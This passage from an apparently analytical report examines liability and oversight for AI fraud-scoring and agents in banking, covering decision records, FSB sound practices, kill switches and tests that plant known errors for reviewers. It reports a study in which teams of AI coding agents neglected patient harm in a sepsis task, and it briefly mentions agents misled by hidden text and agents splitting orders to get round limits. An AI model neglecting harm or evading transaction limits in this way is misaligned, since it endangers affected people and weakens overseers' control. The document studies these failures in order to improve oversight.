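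### Whether holding the firm liable is enough

A customer benefits from having one company to pursue. Importers can't be expected to find out which vendor supplied a score, and a small business can often complain to Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The bank also chose the vendor, set the threshold and earned the fees. If it must pay for mistakes, it has a reason to choose better models and negotiate better contracts. Mills adds that personal accountability can stop a firm from treating fines as an ordinary cost of growth.

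Jaywing, a consultancy that works with lenders, objects that lenders are liable for AI they can't fully audit or control, while the companies that train the models stay outside the FCA's reach. The industry group TheCityUK made a milder version of the point in *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, asking for clearer rules when a supply chain includes unregulated technology companies. Both speak for firms that would benefit from sharing the liability, but the £5 million example suggests they have a case.

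Suppose a faulty update like that one happens once in ten years unless the vendor tests more carefully. Better testing would save the bank an average of £450,000 a year but the vendor only £5,000. If the tests cost £200,000 a year, the vendor won't pay for them itself. The bank would gain by paying for them, provided it knows about the risk and can check that the vendor does the work. Holding the bank liable can therefore lead to better testing even when the vendor pays almost nothing towards the losses.

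The result changes if the vendor's model serves 40 banks on the same terms. A faulty update would cost an average of £20 million a year across all of them, of which the vendor would bear £200,000. The vendor might just be willing to pay for the basic tests, but it would have no financial reason to spend £1 million on better ones, even though they could save the banks many times that amount. Each bank would prefer the others to pay. A vendor worried about losing customers might run the better tests anyway, but only if customers could detect the fault and switch to another model.

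Direct regulation of vendors covers only part of this problem. DORA and the British regime for critical third parties mainly aim to keep services running, so they fit the Raphaels outage better than a model that runs without interruption but gives bad scores. The AI Act's duties for developers of credit-scoring models don't cover fraud detection. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They provide compensation to individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, but they don't cover a business whose payment was blocked.

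The better arrangement keeps the bank liable to the customer and gives widely used vendors some duties of their own, as Reed and colleagues also proposed. The most useful duties would be to notify every bank using a model before changing it, let those banks test the new version first, and tell all of them when one finds a serious fault. A large vendor can refuse these terms to a single bank, but would find it much harder to refuse a regulator acting for 40 banks.

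## Records, named owners and stopping powers

A bank can warn a vendor and the vendor's other customers about a faulty update only if the bank knows which version of the model scored which payments. The importer whose £8,000 payment the bank blocked also needs to know which version scored it and what the analyst saw before she confirmed the block. Each firm in the chain usually stores only its own part of this history, so someone has to decide in advance what the complete record will contain.

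### One complete decision record

A decision record is stored evidence of what the model recommended, who reviewed it, what they saw and what happened next. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a similar record that runs from the source data to the effects of the action, with a separate entry for every handoff between agents. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) lists four kinds of log as the minimum, covering when an agent started, paused and stopped; what it did; which decisions it made or escalated; and how people responded.

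Nobody has tested this framework in a working company. Its sample log, from an agent that drafts emails, shows that a person asked for a different event date. It doesn't show what the person read first or for how long, which is what the importer most needs to know about the analyst. A fuller record of the importer's case might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Payment 20417, £8,000, 10 March, 10:02 |
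| Input | New payee; amount 2.6 times the customer's previous largest; copy of all data the bank sent |
| Model | Vendor's fraud model, version 4.2, in use since 2 March |
| Output | 91 out of 100, mainly because of the new payee and the amount |
| Vendor's caveat | Scores are less reliable for customers who make fewer than 50 payments a year |
| Rule | Propose a block above 85; the head of payment fraud approved this on 14 January |
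| Reviewer | Analyst 317, offshore review centre |
| What she saw | Score, threshold and last five payments; no invoice and no caveat |
| Time on the case | 41 seconds |
| Her decision | Confirmed the block without changes; reason given: "high score" |
| Execution | Contractor's operator 52 stopped the payment and restricted the account at 10:15, under the bank's standing instruction |
| Reversal | The duty manager can release the payment and lift the restriction |
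| Outcome | Duty manager released the payment on 12 March after seeing the invoice; the supplier had already cancelled |

This record shows who decided to block the payment, which was the importer's question. The analyst decided in 41 seconds, under a rule that the head of payment fraud had approved, and without the one sentence that might have made her hesitate. The bank can also use the record to search for every other small customer whose payments version 4.2 has blocked since 2 March. The last line shows that reversing a decision doesn't always undo its effects.

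### How records and caveats get lost

The firms in this chain would probably each store part of the record. The vendor has a request number, the review centre has a ticket and the contractor has a work order. If nothing links the three, the bank has to match them by time. At 50,000 payments a day, about 35 go through every minute, so two clocks that differ by a minute leave dozens of possible matches.

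The firms may also delete their logs at different times. Suppose the vendor keeps its logs for 30 days, the review centre for 90 days and the bank for six years. If the importer complains after four months, the bank can prove that it blocked the payment but can't find out which factors produced the 91 or what was on the analyst's screen. Even with a contractual right to audit the review centre, the bank can't recover files that the centre has deleted. The bank can avoid this by giving each payment one case number that every firm must use, and by copying each firm's entry into its own system on the day of the decision.

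Some information disappears even when every firm keeps its files. The vendor's caveat could vanish in a few steps, none of them careless:

| Stage | What the next person receives |
|---|---|
| Vendor's documentation | 91, but less reliable for customers with few payments |
| Bank's software | 91, high risk |
| Analyst's note | High risk, block confirmed |
| Contractor's instruction | Fraud block, restrict account |

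Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls the loss of caveats as an analysis is passed along "qualification attrition". In Hill's example, an analysis finds with moderate confidence that one option is best if demand stays high enough and a certain supplier remains available. By the time the option reaches the executive who must approve it, it is described only as "optimal". Everyone who handled the analysis may have summarised it reasonably, yet the executive approves something the evidence doesn't support.

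Hill distinguishes this from ordinary shortening. A one-page summary can keep the two conditions even when they are hard to find in a 60-page report. But a caveat is more likely to be lost when there are more handovers. If it has an 80% chance of surviving each of four handovers, it reaches the end only 41% of the time.

Hill's paper is theoretical and reports no data, but Hill suggests an experiment that gives people the same analysis with and without its caveats and compares what they approve. Hill predicts that showing the existing approver the caveats will help more than adding another signature. A bank could test this cheaply on old cases. In the meantime, it could store each caveat in a separate field that its software must display beside the score, so nobody has to remember to copy it.

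AI agents that pass work to one another create the same problem. In a response to the FSB's consultation, Ramasamy argues that the main risk in these systems is in the handoff between agents. Banks typically list and test each model separately and give each its own owner, so nobody is responsible for what gets lost between two of them.

### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

The FSB published its draft of 12 sound practices in June 2026. The draft describes six common forms of human oversight, which a bank could apply to blocked payments as follows:

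| FSB's term | Possible use |
|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | An analyst approves every block |
| Human-on-the-loop | An analyst steps in when the model is unsure |
| AI-in-the-loop | Software monitors the blocks and alerts a person to anything unusual |
| Human-in-command | A manager sets the limits within which an agent may act |
| Kill switch | Staff shut the agent down or reduce its powers |
| Contestability | The importer can appeal to a person |

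The draft also recommends that firms document who is responsible for a system at each stage of its life and have people other than its designers monitor it.

Each AI agent should have its own identifier. Otherwise, 40 agents may share a single system account, and the log will show only that "the system" released a payment. An identifier is most useful if it links to the agent's instructions, permissions, model version and human owner, because a bank can change any of these without changing the agent's name.

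The FSB's draft suggests human approval or dual authorisation when an agent makes a transaction above a set value. It also suggests keeping agents out of payment systems, so that a person has to make the payment. A limit on single transactions is easy to get around by splitting an order, as the hotel's towel order showed, but an identifier for each agent lets a firm apply the limit to everything that agent has ordered.

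The FSB published the final version on 15 October. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB strengthened its advice on agents and called for more intensive oversight of riskier uses. It said firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. It also dropped its earlier suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

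Dropping that suggestion was sensible. A manager who sees a new employee handle 50 invoices well can reasonably expect the 51st to go well too, but an AI agent with the same record may fail on the 51st because of a sentence hidden in the file. But the FSB's practices are still voluntary, so a bank may ignore them unless its own regulator adopts them.

### Planting known errors

Besides reviewers who approve everything, the FSB's draft advises firms to investigate those whose overrides suggest that the agent itself is at fault. A low override rate is a good reason to look closer, but it can't show whether the reviewers are inattentive or the model is good. If the model's error rate is *e*, reviewers catch a share *d* of the errors, and they wrongly change a share *f* of the correct outputs, the override rate is:

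*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Two review centres can have the same override rate but catch very different shares of the model's errors. Suppose each centre checks 10,000 payments and overrides 100 recommendations, all correctly. At the first centre the model made 125 errors, so reviewers caught 80% and missed 25. At the second it made 1,000, so they caught 10% and missed 900. A manager who looks only at the override rate of 1% will think the two centres are equally good.

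The bank can separate them by planting cases with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports use a similar test, in which software adds images of imaginary weapons to X-rays of real bags. If the bank also rechecks the overrides, it can estimate how many errors the model made. Suppose a senior investigator rechecks a centre's 100 overrides and finds that 80 were right. If the reviewers catch half of the planted errors, the model probably made about 160 real ones, and 80 of them got through.

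The planted cases must resemble real mistakes. The workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment were far better at catching simple slips than errors that required knowledge of the rules, so a test made of confused digits would overstate almost any team's ability. Old decisions that customers later proved wrong are a better source. Planted cases should also be rare, since reviewers who expect one every few minutes will be more alert than usual. The software must prevent anyone from acting on them.

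A small test gives only a rough estimate of one person's catch rate. An analyst who catches 10 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate from 27% to 73%. If the analyst catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to 40% to 60%. A bank that plants ten errors with each of 20 analysts can estimate the team's catch rate to within about seven percentage points, but ten errors per analyst give it no good reason to rank individuals.

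### What a named owner changes

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence about divided responsibility, although its subjects are AI agents. The researchers gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine, all running on the same model. The team's project manager split the job into eight parts and gave one to each of the eight coders.

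One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents worked from 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100, 28 of them with sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the agents could not meet both targets and had to choose between safety and cost. Even a program that treated 27 sepsis patients and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 a patient.

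Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five or less with the other two models. On a second task, building a program that recommends news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A firm therefore can't use a model's capability to predict how a team will behave.

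Srinivasan and colleagues then had another AI model read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it harmed patients, or try to fix the harm once they noticed it. Across the models, working alone improved the sepsis result by 24 points. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to four points, so they explained 84% of it, but they explained much less of the gap in the news task. The model reading the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its findings, though it had to support each one with a quotation.

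The attempted fixes are the most useful part for human organisations. In the sepsis task, having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole program didn't close the gap, nor did requiring them to report concerns to the manager. Naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked much better. It raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, and by 32 points when the manager also wrote down the safety requirements for everyone.

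All five models were Anthropic's, and all nine agents could open the same files. A bank's fraud manager can't edit a vendor's model or a contractor's procedures. Still, the result fits the Lacey brief, whose citations nobody was assigned to check. The result suggests that the bank should name one person who answers for the whole chain, and that this person must at least be able to change the threshold, restore an older version of the model and tell the contractor to stop.

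The owner's goals matter as much as her powers. The safety lead caught more sepsis cases at a higher cost because the task forced that trade-off. A manager whose only job is to prevent fraud will likewise tend to block more payments by honest importers, so the bank should also hold her responsible for wrongly blocked payments.

### Stopping the system and working without it

A bank can decide in advance when to stop an AI system. In the earlier example of a faulty update, blocked payments rose from 1,000 a day to 1,500. Chance alone would rarely move the daily count by more than about 100. Paydays and holidays would move it further, but an alarm set at 1,200 would still have gone off on the first day.

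Someone then has to be allowed to act. An analyst might have the power to release one payment, a shift leader to suspend a rule for an hour, and the owner to switch off the model. If the shift leader works for a contractor abroad, she may see the alarm while the bank's managers are asleep. The contract should let her pause the blocks without waiting for them and protect her from a penalty if the alarm is false.

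Switching off a fraud model also lets fraud through, so the bank needs a fallback. Staff can't check every payment by hand, because at four minutes each, all 50,000 payments would take about 417 analysts a day, compared with just over eight for 1,000 blocked payments. A realistic fallback is a cruder rule, such as holding only payments above £5,000 to new payees, which a small team could check by hand.

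That team must still know how to judge a payment without a score. An analyst who has spent three years confirming scores may never have learned. There is little evidence that relying on AI erodes such skills. Hill notes that a survey linked office workers' confidence in generative AI to how much critical thinking they reported, but couldn't show that the AI had caused any loss of ability. The risk is still plausible enough to justify some practice without scores.

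A bank could hide the model's score in 5% of cases and ask analysts to decide for themselves. An analyst who handles 2,400 cases a month would decide 120 of them this way. If each takes ten minutes instead of four, she needs 12 extra hours a month. She keeps her skills, and the bank learns how well its staff do without the model. The bank should also rehearse switching to its backup, since a backup can prove unusable when staff need it, as Raphaels' card processor found.

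### The cost of records and the surveillance of reviewers

Staff time costs more than storage. If each record takes up 50 kilobytes, a year of 50,000 payments a day fills less than a terabyte. Testing one analyst with 100 planted errors a month takes about 4% of her working hours, and typing a useful reason for every decision could take more. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* notes that an agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. Nobody will read most of those steps, even if the bank stores them all.

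The longer a bank keeps these records, the greater the risk that thieves will steal the customers' financial details in them or that an opponent in a lawsuit will demand the records. Data protection law also generally forbids a bank to keep such details longer than it needs. A bank can limit these risks by keeping full records of decisions that went against someone until the time for complaints and claims has passed. For routine approvals, it can keep a short entry for each and full records for only a random sample.

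The surveillance objection is harder to answer. A record showing that analyst 317 spent 41 seconds on a case makes it easy for the contractor to discipline her, and analysts who know this may leave files open while they do something else. The record would also describe the least powerful person in the chain in the most detail. A bank can store what was on the screen without recording the analyst's face or keystrokes, report catch rates by team, and forbid the contractor to base pay on time per case. It should document managers' choices just as closely, including who set the threshold and how many cases managers expected the analyst to clear in a shift.

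Analysts may also want some of these records kept, since internal messages cleared the paralegal in the Ayinde case. Analyst 317 could defend herself the same way if the record showed that nobody had given her the invoice or the vendor's caveat, and if she had the right to see that record.
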